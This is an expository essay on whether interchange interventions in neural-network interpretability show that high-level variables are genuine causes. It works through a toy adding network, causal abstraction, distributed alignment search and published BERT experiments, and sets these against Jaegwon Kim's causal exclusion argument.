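# Whether interventions show that high-level variables in neural networks are causes, given the exclusion problem

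## The question and the terms it needs

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens between input and output, usually describe a network in coarser terms than its individual numbers. They might say, for instance, that a network trained on arithmetic adds its first two inputs and then adds the third. A high-level variable is a quantity in such a description, like the sum of the first two inputs, whose value comes from several of the network's internal numbers. To test whether it is a cause of the output, researchers overwrite some of the internal numbers while the network is running and check whether the output changes as the description predicts.

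Philosophers of mind have long argued about whether high-level properties can be causes. The best-known reason for doubt is Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument, according to which, if lower-level facts fix a property, those facts also cause everything the property seems to cause, leaving nothing for the property itself to cause. Kim was writing about minds and brains, but a neural network's internal numbers likewise fix the value of every high-level variable that interpretability researchers propose. The question is whether the overwriting experiments show that these variables are causes, or only that the underlying numbers are.

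### A network that adds three numbers

A very small network is enough to state the problem. It takes three whole numbers from 0 to 9, called x, y and z. Three hidden units copy the inputs, so h1 = x, h2 = y and h3 = z. The output is h1 + h2 + h3. On the input (1, 2, 5), the hidden units hold 1, 2 and 5, and the output is 8.

A unit's activation is the number it holds on a given run. Large networks repeat the same layout many times. In *Position*, a paper on the causal vocabulary that interpretability needs, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) define each layer's activations as a function of the previous layer's, from the input through to the output.

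The high-level variable is S = h1 + h2. Using S, we can describe the network more briefly as adding the first two numbers, then adding the third. The example simplifies one from Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, in which a network adds three integers and is hypothesized to compute x + y at one internal location before adding z. Here the intermediate sum is spread over h1 and h2, which makes the example more like real networks than a version with a single unit for the sum would be. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, recall research from the 1980s showing that gradient descent, the standard training method, tends to spread information over many units in overlapping patterns, so that a meaningful quantity rarely has its own unit.

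### How S is tied to the activations

The dispute arises from two facts about S. The first is that S supervenes on the pair (h1, h2). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* sums up this relation in the slogan "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference", and illustrates it with a perfect forger, whose copy of a painting matches the original down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy must also match the original in colour and shape, since these could differ only if something microphysical differed, but it is still a forgery. Similarly, if S is 3 on one run of the network and 6 on another, h1 or h2 must differ between the runs, because equal pairs of numbers have equal sums.

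The same relation, read in the other direction, is determination. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* explains that sameness in the base guarantees sameness in whatever supervenes on it. If h1 is 1 and h2 is 2, S must be 3, whatever else is true of the network. Philosophers have worried that supervenience is only a pattern of covariation, which may be a sign that one thing determines another but doesn't explain how. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience* traces this concern back to the 1980s. In this case, h1 and h2 determine S because S is defined as a function of them.

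The other fact is multiple realization. The pairs (0, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 0) all give S = 3. Each is a realizer of that value, meaning the pattern of activations that fixes it on a given occasion. With inputs from 0 to 9, there are 100 possible pairs but only 19 possible sums. S = 0 and S = 18 have one realizer each, while S = 9 has ten. So the activations can change while S stays the same, but S can't change unless the activations do.

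Hilary Putnam introduced multiple realization into the philosophy of mind in a series of papers in the 1960s. The usual example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, is pain. Many philosophers hold that very different physical states can realize it, so a human and an octopus might both be in pain even though their nervous systems have little in common. John Bickle later distinguished a more radical form, which the encyclopedia treats separately, in which the same system realizes a single mental kind through different physical states at different times. The toy network is a case of this radical form because the same three units give S = 3 through (1, 2) on one run and through (0, 3) on the next.

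Multiple realization seems to rule out a quick answer to the exclusion argument, which is that S's being 3 and the pair's being (1, 2) are identical, so there is only one cause and no competition. S can be 3 when the pair is not (1, 2), which suggests that the two are not identical. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, use the same reasoning to deny that pain is identical with any one kind of neural state. Several philosophers dispute this inference, but the exclusion argument depends on it.

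### Causal models and interventions

A causal model specifies how variables depend on one another. In the definition that Geiger and colleagues use in the 2025 paper, it consists of a set of variables, each with its possible values, and a function for each variable that calculates its value from those of certain other variables, called its parents. Given the values of the variables without parents, one can calculate all the rest.

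The toy network is a causal model with seven variables. The inputs have no parents, each hidden unit has one input as its parent, and the output has the three hidden units as its parents. The shorter description is a second causal model with five variables: x, y, z, S and the output, where S = x + y and the output is S + z. The two models agree on the output for all 1,000 possible inputs. This is weak evidence that the shorter model describes what happens inside the network, because a model that first added y and z would give the same outputs.

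Such a model is causal because it also covers cases in which something interferes with the system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, a causal model predicts the effects of interventions and determines what would have happened had things been different. An intervention on a variable replaces its function with a constant. If the input is (1, 2, 5) and an intervention sets h1 to 4, the output becomes 4 + 2 + 5 = 11. The intervention cuts the link from x to h1 and leaves everything upstream unchanged, so x is still 1. Feeding the network (4, 2, 5) from the start would also give 11, but it would not show that the effect of x passes through h1.

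The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a suitably exogenous causal process, one that comes from outside the system under study and need not involve human action. For example, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in h1 could count as an intervention.

Some philosophers take causes to be events, and others take them to be facts. Those who work with causal models often take them to be values of variables, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation*. In that usage, "S is a cause of the output" is shorthand for a claim about values, which for the input (1, 2, 5) is that S's having the value 3 is a cause of the output's having the value 8.

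In the five-variable model, S can be set directly. Setting it to 6 when z is 5 gives an output of 11. In the network, setting S to 6 requires writing a pair of values into h1 and h2, and (4, 2), (1, 5) and several other pairs would all work. Interchange interventions, the standard technique, take the pair from a run on a different input.

### Three claims about S

Interpretability papers often conflate three claims that are easy to distinguish in the toy network: that S can be read from the network, that the output depends on S, and that S itself brings about the output.

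S can be read off if someone who sees the activations can work out its value. Researchers test this with a probe, a small model trained to predict a quantity from a larger model's activations. In the toy network, the probe need only add h1 and h2. But a probe can succeed even when the quantity it recovers plays no part in producing the output. Geiger and colleagues showed this in their 2021 paper with a network that takes three inputs, i, j and k, and has three hidden units. The first unit holds i + j, the second holds i + j + k and the third holds k, but only the second has a connection of non-zero strength to the output. On the input (1, 2, 5), the units hold 3, 8 and 5, and the output is 8. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j without error, yet overwriting that unit with 100 leaves the output at 8. Across ordinary runs, the unit's value and the output tend to rise together only because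 both depend on the same inputs.

The output depends on S if changing S would change the output. With the input at (1, 2, 5), so that h3 stays at 5, overwriting the other two hidden units in the toy network gives these results:

| Values written into h1 and h2 | S | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 (as they were) | 3 | 8 |
| 2, 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 0, 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 4, 2 | 6 | 11 |
| 1, 5 | 6 | 11 |

The output moves when S moves and stays put when only the realizer changes. No amount of probing could have shown this.

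The gap between the two claims causes trouble in practice. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which a probe was highly accurate, but pushing the model's activations along the direction the probe had found did not reliably change the model's behaviour. They sort such cases using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", which has three rungs: what correlates with what, what changes when an experimenter changes something, and what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. They illustrate the rungs with a language model's refusal of harmful requests. On the first rung, finding that a representation predicts refusal shows that refusal can be decoded from it. On the second, if replacing the representation changes how often the model refuses, then intervening there has an effect under the conditions tested, but this does not show that the representation is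 *the* mechanism of refusal. The third rung is about what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular harmful request that it complied with.

Even the top rung is about dependence. In the toy network it yields true statements such as "had S been 6 on this run, with z still 5, the output would have been 11", but these don't settle whether S *itself* brings about the output. In an example from the philosophical literature, a soprano sings a high note and a glass shatters. The note carries a word with a meaning, but in the view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) takes from the philosopher Fred Dretske, the acoustic properties of the sound break the glass and the meaning contributes nothing. If she would have sung a word with another meaning at a lower pitch, and the glass would then have survived, the shattering depends on the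 meaning. Yet the meaning still does not seem to have broken the glass.

Philosophers call a property in this position a freeloader. The effect varies with it only because it is tied to something else that causes the effect. The same suspicion applies to S, because the output unit receives h1, h2 and h3 but never S as a separate quantity. Every intervention in the table that altered S did so by altering h1 or h2, and supervenience guarantees that there is no other way to alter it. The comparison with the soprano is imperfect, and the difference may favour S. The meaning of a sound depends on a language as well as on the sound, whereas h1 and h2 fix S completely. It is disputed whether so tight a connection makes S more of a freeloader or less of one. The assumption that causation requires more than dependence is also disputed.

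### The puzzle

On the input (1, 2, 5), the activations h1 = 1, h2 = 2 and h3 = 5 are together sufficient for the output 8. S is 3 on the same run, but this is apparently a different fact from the pair (h1, h2) being (1, 2), since other pairs would also have made S equal 3. If S adds nothing to what the activations already do, it seems a mistake to call S a cause, however reliably the output follows it. If S does add something, then S and h3 look like a second sufficient cause of an output that already had one.

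The same question has long been asked about minds. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a mental property M has a physical realizer P, and P is enough to produce the behaviour, so M appears to play no causal role. The modern discussion goes back to Norman Malcolm in 1968 and above all to Kim's later refinements. The argument threatens every property that physical systems can realize in more than one way, including S and the properties of biology and geology. Some philosophers find that reassuring, because they think biological and geological properties obviously are causes and the argument must therefore go wrong somewhere. Others reply that this confidence is itself open to metaphysical challenge, and that even someone who shares it must explain *how* such properties could be causes when their realizers seem to do everything.

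Much of the exclusion problem rests on assumptions when it is applied to brains. Nobody can record every neuron in a working human brain, let alone set each one to a chosen value. Philosophers cite the record of physics and physiology to defend the empirical claim that physical effects always have sufficient physical causes. They also have to argue that pain supervenes on neural states and that it has many realizers.

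Every one of these points can be checked in the toy network. Its definition shows that only h1, h2 and h3 feed the output. The four realizers of S = 3 can be listed. An experimenter can run all 1,000 inputs and write any values into the hidden units. Larger networks are harder to survey but no different in kind, and Geiger and colleagues described neural networks in 2021 as "completely closed and controlled systems". They open their 2025 paper by imagining a science of the mind with unlimited power to record and alter neural activity, and observe that researchers often have this power over artificial networks, within the limits of what their tools can compute.

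Such access does not settle the question. In a post on explaining deep learning models, the Stanford AI Lab describes something of a paradox, in which people know exactly how all of a network's components causally interact and can follow its operations step by step, yet still cannot tell what they want to know, such as whether the model is safe to deploy. They want explanations in higher-level terms that are also faithful to the details. For the toy network, two people could agree on every activation and on the result of every possible intervention, and still disagree about whether S is a cause. More measurement would not resolve this, because they disagree about what it takes to be a cause.

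## How interchange interventions test a high-level variable

An interchange intervention takes activations from a network's run on one input, the source, and writes them into its run on another, the base. Many papers call this activation patching. Geiger and colleagues built a three-stage method around it in their 2021 paper. Researchers first propose a causal model as a hypothesis about the network. They then search for the activations that correspond to each variable in the model, and finally use interchange interventions to check whether those activations play the role those variables have in the model.

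### The test on the toy network

The hypothesis for the toy network is the five-variable model, in which S = x + y and the output is S + z. The proposed location of S is the pair (h1, h2), and the value of S is h1 + h2. This correspondence between the pair and S is the alignment map.

Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 4) and the source input is (5, 1, 0). Without intervention, the base run has activations of 1, 2 and 4 and an output of 7. The source run has activations of 5, 1 and 0, so S is 6 and the output is also 6. The intervention reruns the base with h1 and h2 set to their source values, 5 and 1. The third unit still holds 4, so the output is 5 + 1 + 4 = 10.

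To get the prediction, we make the same intervention in the high-level model. We keep the base input but set S to 6, its value on the source input. The model then outputs 6 + 4 = 10, which matches the network's output. Neither input gives 10 in an ordinary run, so the network has not simply repeated its usual answer to one of them.

A single match proves little, but the 1,000 possible inputs give a million ordered pairs of base and source, and the toy network passes on all of them. If the base is (x, y, z) and the source is (x′, y′, z′), the patched network and the high-level model both give x′ + y′ + z. Some of these interventions change the realizer without changing S. For example, patching from (3, 0, 9) replaces (1, 2) with (3, 0) and leaves the output at 7.

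A bad alignment map quickly fails this test. If the researcher had guessed that h1 alone carries S, patching it would have given 5 + 2 + 4 = 11 instead of 10. Patching all three units would have given 6, because it would also have copied the source's z. The test also detects a case where a probe would give a misleading result, in which a unit holds the sum of the first two inputs but has no working connection to the output. Patching that unit leaves the output at 7.

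The conversion from activations to S was obvious in this example, but it isn't in a large network. Researchers don't have to guess it, though. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that the conversion follows once researchers have chosen which units to test and matched the inputs of the two models. They run both models on the same input and pair up the results. On (5, 1, 0), the units hold (5, 1) and the high-level model has S = 6, so (5, 1) stands for 6. This procedure fails if two inputs produce the same activations but the high-level model assigns them different values. For example, if h1 alone is supposed to carry S, then h1 = 5 has to stand for 6 on (5, 1, 0) and for 7 on (5, 2, 0), so the proposed abstraction fails before any patching.

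The procedure also leaves the conversion undefined for activations that no input produces. An experimenter can set h1 to 100, but the high-level model doesn't predict the result. An ordinary interchange intervention avoids this problem because each group of values it writes comes from a real run.

### Exact transformation and constructive abstraction

The matching of the two outputs is an instance of a more general relation between causal models. Let L be the low-level model, here the network, and H the high-level one. If i is an intervention on L, then L_i is the network with that intervention in place, and Solve(L_i) is the full list of values its variables take. Two translations connect the models. The first, τ (tau), turns a list of values for the network's variables into a list for the high-level variables. The second, ω (omega), turns an intervention on the network into an intervention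 on the high-level model. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

To compute the left side of the equation, one intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. To compute the right side, one translates the intervention first and then runs the high-level model. The equation requires the two results to be equal. In the toy example, i fixes the input at (1, 2, 4) and sets h1 to 5 and h2 to 1. The network then has h3 = 4 and an output of 10, which τ translates to x = 1, y = 2, z = 4, S = 6 and an output of 10. ω translates the intervention to "fix the input at (1, 2, 4) and set S to 6", and running the high-level model under that intervention gives the same five values.

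If one model is an exact transformation of another, the two agree about what happens and about what would happen under any intervention covered by ω, the map that translates low-level interventions into high-level ones. The definition also requires ω to respect inclusion, so that if one low-level intervention contains another, its translation contains the other's translation. Geiger and colleagues (2025) describe exact transformation as one of the most general definitions of abstraction and credit the original notion to Paul Rubenstein and others, who published it in 2017.

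Constructive abstraction is a stricter relation and the usual target of interpretability experiments. The researcher must sort the network's variables into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, with a leftover group for whatever the high-level model ignores. Each group needs its own function from activations to high-level values. H is a constructive abstraction of L if the translations built from these groups and functions satisfy the equation above. Only interventions that set whole groups count. Writing 5 into h1 while leaving h2 alone changes the output, but it sets only half of the group for S, so the high-level model has no matching intervention.

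Geiger and colleagues prove that any such sorting breaks down into three operations, all of which occur in the toy network. The first, marginalization, drops a variable and connects its parents directly to its children. Dropping h3, for example, makes the output depend directly on z. The second merges variables, combining h1 and h2 into a single variable with 100 possible values. The third merges values, reducing those 100 pairs to 19 sums. This last step removes the differences between realizers of the same sum from the high-level model.

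If we went further and merged the sums into "odd" and "even", the resulting model would not be an abstraction of the network. The pairs (1, 2) and (4, 1) would both count as odd, but with z = 4 they lead to outputs of 7 and 9, and no function of z and "odd" could give both. Whether a variable passes the test therefore depends on how the differences it leaves out affect the network's output.

*Causal Abstraction* includes a larger example that can still be checked completely. In the task, hierarchical equality, the input is two pairs of shapes, and the right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" if only one matches. The high-level model compares the shapes in each pair, then checks whether the two comparisons agree. Geiger and colleagues chose a network's weights by hand so that four units in its first hidden layer would carry the first comparison and four others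 the second. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs and 6,561 ways to choose a base and one source. Patching both comparisons at once, each from its own source, gives 531,441 combinations. They confirmed with code that the equation holds in every case.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely satisfy the equation perfectly, so researchers measure how close they come. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction. If the base and the source are always the same input, patching changes nothing, and the measure equals ordinary task accuracy.

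The following figures are for networks that add three numbers, with every pair of base and source equally likely. In each case the hypothesis is that the patched units carry the sum of the first two numbers.

| Units patched | When the output matches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | Always | 100% |
| h1 only | When both inputs have the same y | 10% |
| h1, h2 and h3 | When both inputs have the same z | 10% |
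| A unit that holds x + y but has no effect on the output | When both inputs have the same x + y | 6.7% |

The last row shows that a low score need not mean partial success. The unit does nothing, and all of its matches come from pairs for which the high-level model predicts no change in the output. Such matches become more common when there are fewer possible outputs. In a task with two equally common answers, about half of all pairs will often match whatever the researcher patches. Geiger and colleagues addressed this in 2021 by singling out "impactful" pairs, for which the high-level model predicts that the intervention will change the answer. The idle unit would score zero on these pairs.

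The score also depends on which interventions the researcher samples, and it compares only the final outputs. A score of 95% could mean that small errors are scattered across all kinds of input, or that the high-level model is always wrong on one rare kind.

### Variables spread over many units

The early experiments looked for high-level variables in separate groups of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) explains why this search can miss a variable. Its example is a network that computes "p and q" from two inputs, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Rounded to two decimal places, the first hidden unit's activation is 0.94p − 0.34q and the second's is 0.34p + 0.94q. The network outputs "true" if the two activations add up to more than 1.8, which gives the right answer on all four possible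 inputs.

Suppose a researcher guesses that the first unit carries p, and tests this with a base in which p is false and q is true and a source in which both are true. Patching the first unit changes its activation from −0.34 to 0.60. The total is now 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the network still outputs "false", whereas the high-level model with p set to true predicts "true". Patching the second unit instead also fails, because each unit mixes p and q.

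The mixture is a rotation. If we plot the two activations as a point on a plane, it is the point (p, q) turned 20 degrees about the origin. Turning the axes by the same angle recovers p along one axis and q along the other, so the network does encode p, but across both units. We can replace the p coordinate with its value from the source, keep the q coordinate from the base, and turn the point back. The units then hold 0.60 and 1.28, the total is 1.88, and the network outputs "true", as predicted.

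A distributed interchange intervention rotates the activations from the base and source runs, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, reverses the rotation and lets the network continue. In the toy network, one axis can represent the sum h1 + h2 and another the difference h1 − h2. In the base (1, 2, 4) the difference is −1, and in the source (5, 1, 0) the sum is 6. Swapping only the sum sets h1 to 2.5 and h2 to 3.5, and the output is again 10. This changes S more selectively than copying the whole pair, because it preserves the difference between the units. However, no input gives the toy network activations of 2.5 and 3.5, so a distributed intervention can put a network into a state that it would not reach in ordinary use.

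Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to learn the right rotation, which nobody can find by eye in a layer with hundreds of units. It performs distributed interchange interventions on many combinations of base and source, compares the network's outputs with the high-level model's predictions, and adjusts the rotation to reduce the mismatch. The network's weights stay fixed. Researchers still have to choose the layer and how many rotated coordinates to assign to each variable.

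A high score confirms a prediction if researchers fixed the alignment before testing. When they learn a rotation instead, they are searching for interventions that give a high score, so finding them is evidence for the variable only if the same search would have failed on a network without that variable.

### The first studies of trained networks

Geiger and colleagues tried the method on language in 2021, before distributed alignment search existed. The task was natural language inference, in which a network takes two sentences and classifies the first as entailing the second, contradicting it or doing neither. In their data, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The high-level model was the program that had generated the sentences from templates and worked out the correct answers. It worked out each answer through a tree of small steps, first computing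 how the matching words in the two sentences were related, then the matching phrases, and finally the whole sentences.

BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text, answered 88.50% of the test questions correctly after further training. An LSTM, an older design that processes a sentence word by word, started from random weights and reached only 46.32%. The researchers asked whether BERT succeeded because it had come to follow something like the program's steps.

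For each phrase-level step, the team looked for a location in the network that carried its result. They took 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly and patched every example into every other, making a million ordered pairs per location. They did not expect the high-level model to hold everywhere, so they looked for the largest set of examples in which every interchange, in both directions, had the predicted result and at least one changed the output. For almost all steps, BERT had a location where this set contained a significant share of the examples. The sets for the LSTM were much smaller.

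Probes could recover the relation between the objects of the two sentences from nearly every location the team examined in BERT, but patching showed that only a few of those locations used the information in the way the high-level model required. The best one was in the fourth layer, at the position of the adjective describing the first sentence's object.

The team selected each set of examples after seeing which interchanges worked, so the study shows only that the high-level model fits BERT on some part of the data. The training data also included pairs of phrases labelled with the relations that the program had computed for them, so BERT had practised the intermediate steps directly. Without these extra examples, its test accuracy fell to 54.51%. The study is therefore good evidence that a network can carry such variables, but weaker evidence that networks learn them without being trained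 on the intermediate steps.

In the 2023 study with distributed alignment search, Geiger and colleagues trained a small network with three hidden layers on hierarchical equality without this kind of help, using random vectors in place of shapes. The trained network answered perfectly, even for vectors that were not in its training data. They then tested three high-level models, all of which give the right answers. One computes both comparisons before combining them, another computes only the first comparison as a separate step, and the third stores only the identity of the first object and computes the rest at the end.

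These are the best interchange intervention accuracies that the team found in the first hidden layer:

| High-level variables | Learned rotation | Search over groups of neurons | Neurons closest to the learned rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons | 100% | 60% | 73% |
| First comparison only | 99% | 64% | 60% |
| Identity of the first object | 52% | 50% | 46% |

Since there are only two answers, a score near 50% is no better than chance. A researcher who relied on the search over groups of neurons would have concluded that the network did not compute the two comparisons separately, but the learned rotation gave a perfect score. The bottom row shows that learning a rotation does not produce a good score for every hypothesis. The procedure could not produce one for the identity of the first object, even though the network had received that object as part of its input.

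Geiger and colleagues also ran the search on networks with random weights, whose answers were no better than chance. The search achieved nothing in small networks, but its accuracy began to rise when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They treat this as a check that the method cannot construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. The result for small networks supports that claim, but the rise in large ones suggests that a flexible enough search can find useful directions in a network that has learned nothing. The scores in the table also come from the data used to fit the rotations, and each is the best of three attempts.

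### A perfect score for a variable that breaks apart

A second experiment in the same paper bears more directly on what a high-level variable is. BERT had to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs by one word, such as whether "a man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car". The high-level model has one variable for whether the first word entails the second, as "taxi" entails "car", and another for whether the sentences contain a negation, which reverses the answer. Distributed alignment search found a rotation in BERT's ninth layer with an accuracy of 100%.

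Geiger and colleagues then tested whether the part of the layer that carried the entailment variable could be divided further. They learned a second rotation inside it to look for a smaller part that carried only the identity of one of the words. In BERT they found one, with an accuracy of up to 98%. The larger part was therefore closer to a record of the two words, from which later layers could compute the relation, than to a record of whether one word entails the other. The same test failed in the equality network, with accuracies of about 50%. They could not separate the first object's identity from the network's stored result of the comparison, and on this basis they conclude that the network "truly implements a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm".

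By this standard, the pair (h1, h2) in the toy network is like the entailment variable. Patching the pair gives perfect accuracy for S, but patching h1 alone also gives perfect accuracy for x, and patching h2 alone gives it for y. The hidden units store the two numbers, and the network adds them only at the output. The output still responds to the pair exactly as it would if the network had stored the sum. So a perfect score shows that the patched activations affect the output only through their sum, but not whether the network has computed that sum by that point.

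### Later work on language models

Researchers have since applied this approach to much larger models. The 2025 paper by Geiger and colleagues lists studies that look for high-level variables behind arithmetic, factual recall, sentiment judgements and keeping track of which properties belong to which objects. Nearly all rely on the assumption that a linear transformation, such as a rotation, will reveal the variable if it is there.

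The assumption has exceptions. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols can store a symbol's position in the size of an activation pattern and its identity in the pattern's direction, so no rotation can separate the two. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model when they wrote. This is encouraging for the method, but studies that search only for linear structure are unlikely to find nonlinear structure.

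Aaron Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark in 2025 to compare methods by a common standard. One of its two tracks uses interchange interventions to score how well each method locates a given high-level variable inside a language model. Distributed alignment search did best. Sparse autoencoders, which learn to represent a layer's activations as combinations of many features, did no better than the raw neurons. The comparison was not quite even, because distributed alignment search fits its directions to the variable under test, while a sparse autoencoder learns its features without reference to any particular variable. Still, the result suggests that the advantage seen in the small equality network carries over to language models.

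### What researchers conclude from success

In the 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues conclude from a successful test that the patched activations encode the value of the high-level variable, and that these activations do in the network what the variable does in the high-level model. For S, the second conclusion means that the first two inputs determine the pair, that the pair combines with z to determine the output, and that nothing else about the pair affects the output.

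The 2025 paper connects this with a philosophical account of representation, on which a state represents something if it carries information about it, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the state can misrepresent it. An interchange intervention can show that the third condition holds. After the patch in the toy network, the pair (5, 1) stands for a sum of 6 while the first two inputs still add up to 3, and the output is off by the difference, 3.

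The paper's main claim is the principle of "no computation without abstraction", which holds that a system implements a computation only if the computation, understood as a causal model, is a constructive abstraction of the system under some translation. A translation redescribes the system's variables without losing information, as the rotations in distributed alignment search do. The translation is needed because no groups of neurons in the trained equality network matched the two comparisons, which only a rotation revealed.

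The principle gives a necessary but not sufficient condition. If S fails the test under every translation, the network does not compute by way of S, but even if S passes, the network may still fail to implement the high-level model in some further sense that matters. Geiger and colleagues have reason to be cautious, since the principle as stated allows any translation, and they discuss a result from the same year showing that with this much freedom almost any algorithm can be mapped to almost any network.

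Geiger and colleagues treat a successful test as a causal finding because they assume from the outset that computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation, and they follow the philosopher James Woodward on what causal explanation requires. On Woodward's view, known as interventionism, X is a cause of Y if some suitable manipulation of X would change Y. To explain an outcome is to identify what makes a difference to it, say what would have happened if things had been different, and show how one could in principle control it. Citing a variable that passes the interchange test appears to do all of this. Geiger and colleagues do not defend interventionism against rival theories of causation, and their case for the principle does not address Kim's exclusion argument.

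## Kim's argument that the activations do all the causal work

If Kim's argument is sound, a variable like S is not a cause even when it passes every interchange intervention, because the activations cause everything that S appears to cause. Kim set out the argument in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998) and revised it in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005). He aimed it at nonreductive physicalism, the view that physical facts fix all mental facts even though mental properties are not physical properties. A similar view about a network is that the activations fix S even though S is not identical to them. To apply his argument to the toy network, we replace the mental property with S and the physical property with the pair (h1, h2).

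### The premises

Kim supposes, for the sake of argument, that mental events sometimes cause other events, and then tries to derive a contradiction. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *The “Supervenience Argument”*, reconstruct the reasoning of the 2005 book in detail. In outline, it needs five premises, each of which has a counterpart in the network:

| Premise | In Kim's argument | In the toy network |
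|---|---|---|
| Supervenience | Physical properties fix mental properties | The pair (h1, h2) fixes S |
| Distinctness | Mental properties are not identical with physical ones | S's being 3 is not the same as the pair's being (1, 2) |
| Causal closure | A physical event with a cause at some time has a sufficient physical cause at that time | The hidden activations are sufficient for the output |
| No systematic overdetermination | Actions do not routinely have two independent sufficient causes | Outputs do not routinely have two independent sufficient causes |
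| Exclusion | An event has only one sufficient cause at a time, unless it is overdetermined | The same principle, applied to outputs |

Supervenience and closure both hold in the network by construction, whereas closure in the physical world needs empirical support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "no-gap" argument for closure, that physicists have never needed to cite a mental cause to fully explain a physical event, and probably never will.

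The network's version of closure depends on the computer running the program correctly. If a cosmic ray flipped a bit in the memory that holds the output, the output would change without any change in h1, h2 or h3. The activations are therefore sufficient within the program, but they do not form a closed physical system.

Kim's version of closure leaves open whether a physical event with a physical cause can also have a mental one. A stronger version, on which physical events have *only* physical causes, would rule this out immediately. Kim declined to use it because, in a remark that Marras and Yli-Vakkuri quote, it would be like "starting your argument with mind-body causation already ruled out". Similarly, the premise that only activations can cause outputs would rule out S as a cause with just as little argument.

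Distinctness holds at least in the sense that a run can have S = 3 without the pair (1, 2). The remaining two premises are general claims about causation, which nobody can confirm by inspecting a network. Kim allows that overdetermination sometimes occurs. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* (Beakley, 2002) discusses his examples, which include a fire that faulty wiring and a lightning strike both start, and a man whom two assassins shoot dead. But Kim finds it absurd that every human action should be overdetermined. In the toy network, S and the pair would have to overdetermine their effect on all 1,000 inputs.

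### From S to the output

On the input (1, 2, 5), suppose that S = 3 and h3 = 5 are together sufficient to cause the output 8. The pair's values (1, 2) and h3 = 5 are also together sufficient. By distinctness, S's being 3 and the pair's being (1, 2) are different causes. They occur at the same time, so neither causes the output by first causing the other. If the output is not overdetermined, then by exclusion only one of them can be its cause. It has to be the pair, because otherwise the output would have no sufficient cause among the activations, which would violate closure. S is therefore not a cause of the output.

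This form of exclusion limits only the number of sufficient causes, so one might reply that S is a partial cause. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* notes that Kim's 2005 book also contains a stronger reading, on which an event with a sufficient cause can have no other cause, partial or complete. Only this stronger reading would exclude many of the variables in trained networks. If a variable has an interchange intervention accuracy of 90%, the output differs from the high-level model's prediction after one intervention in ten, so the variable is not strictly sufficient for the output, even in combination with the model's other variables. The stronger reading is harder to defend because it rules out more than duplicate causes.

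### From one high-level variable to another

Kim's argument also covers cases in which one mental event seems to cause another, as when one thought leads to the next. Interpretability researchers make similar claims when their high-level models contain chains of variables. For example, suppose we spread the toy network's output over two units, with o1 = h1 + h3 and o2 = h2, and let T be their total. On the input (1, 2, 5), the units hold 6 and 2, so T is 8. S seems to be a cause of T.

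However, once the units hold 6 and 2, T has to be 8, whatever happened earlier in the network. Kim sees a tension between explaining T's value by the earlier value of S and explaining it by the present values of o1 and o2. He resolves it by concluding that a property can cause a supervening property only by causing that property's realizer. For example, the only way to raise a football team's total for the season is to get the team to score in a match. Likewise, S can affect T only by affecting o1 and o2. But h1, h2 and h3 are already sufficient for the values of o1 and o2, so the exclusion argument applies again and rules out S as a cause.

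Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, doubts that the two explanations are in tension. They are not independent, he argues, because the earlier property's realizer produces the later property's realizer. He still accepts Kim's conclusion that the earlier property must cause the later property's realizer.

The two-unit network gives a reason not to grant it so quickly. If S is 3 and h3 is 5, T must be 8, but o1 and o2 need not hold 6 and 2. If h1 and h2 had held 0 and 3, S would still have been 3, but o1 and o2 would have held 5 and 3. A defender of Kim could say that S makes o1 and o2 hold *some* pair that adds up to 8, but that just means S makes T equal 8.

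Kim can reach his conclusion without this step, so its failure does not show that S is a cause. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri identify a further principle in his reasoning, that whatever is sufficient for a cause is also a cause of the same effect. The pair (1, 2) is sufficient for S's being 3, so if S's being 3 is a cause of T's being 8, the pair is too. Exclusion then applies directly to T. They also point out that this version of the argument does not need closure, since supervenience already provides the rival cause.

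### Reducible or inert

Kim concludes that nonreductive physicalists must give up either distinctness or the supposition that mental events are causes. They cannot drop supervenience or closure and remain physicalists, and he regards exclusion as a general constraint on causation that everyone should accept. If a mental property is identical with a physical one, it is reducible, and Kim accepts that it then has all the causal powers of the physical property. If it is not identical with a physical property, it is epiphenomenal: it has causes but no effects. On this reasoning, S is either nothing more than the activations or a by-product of them.

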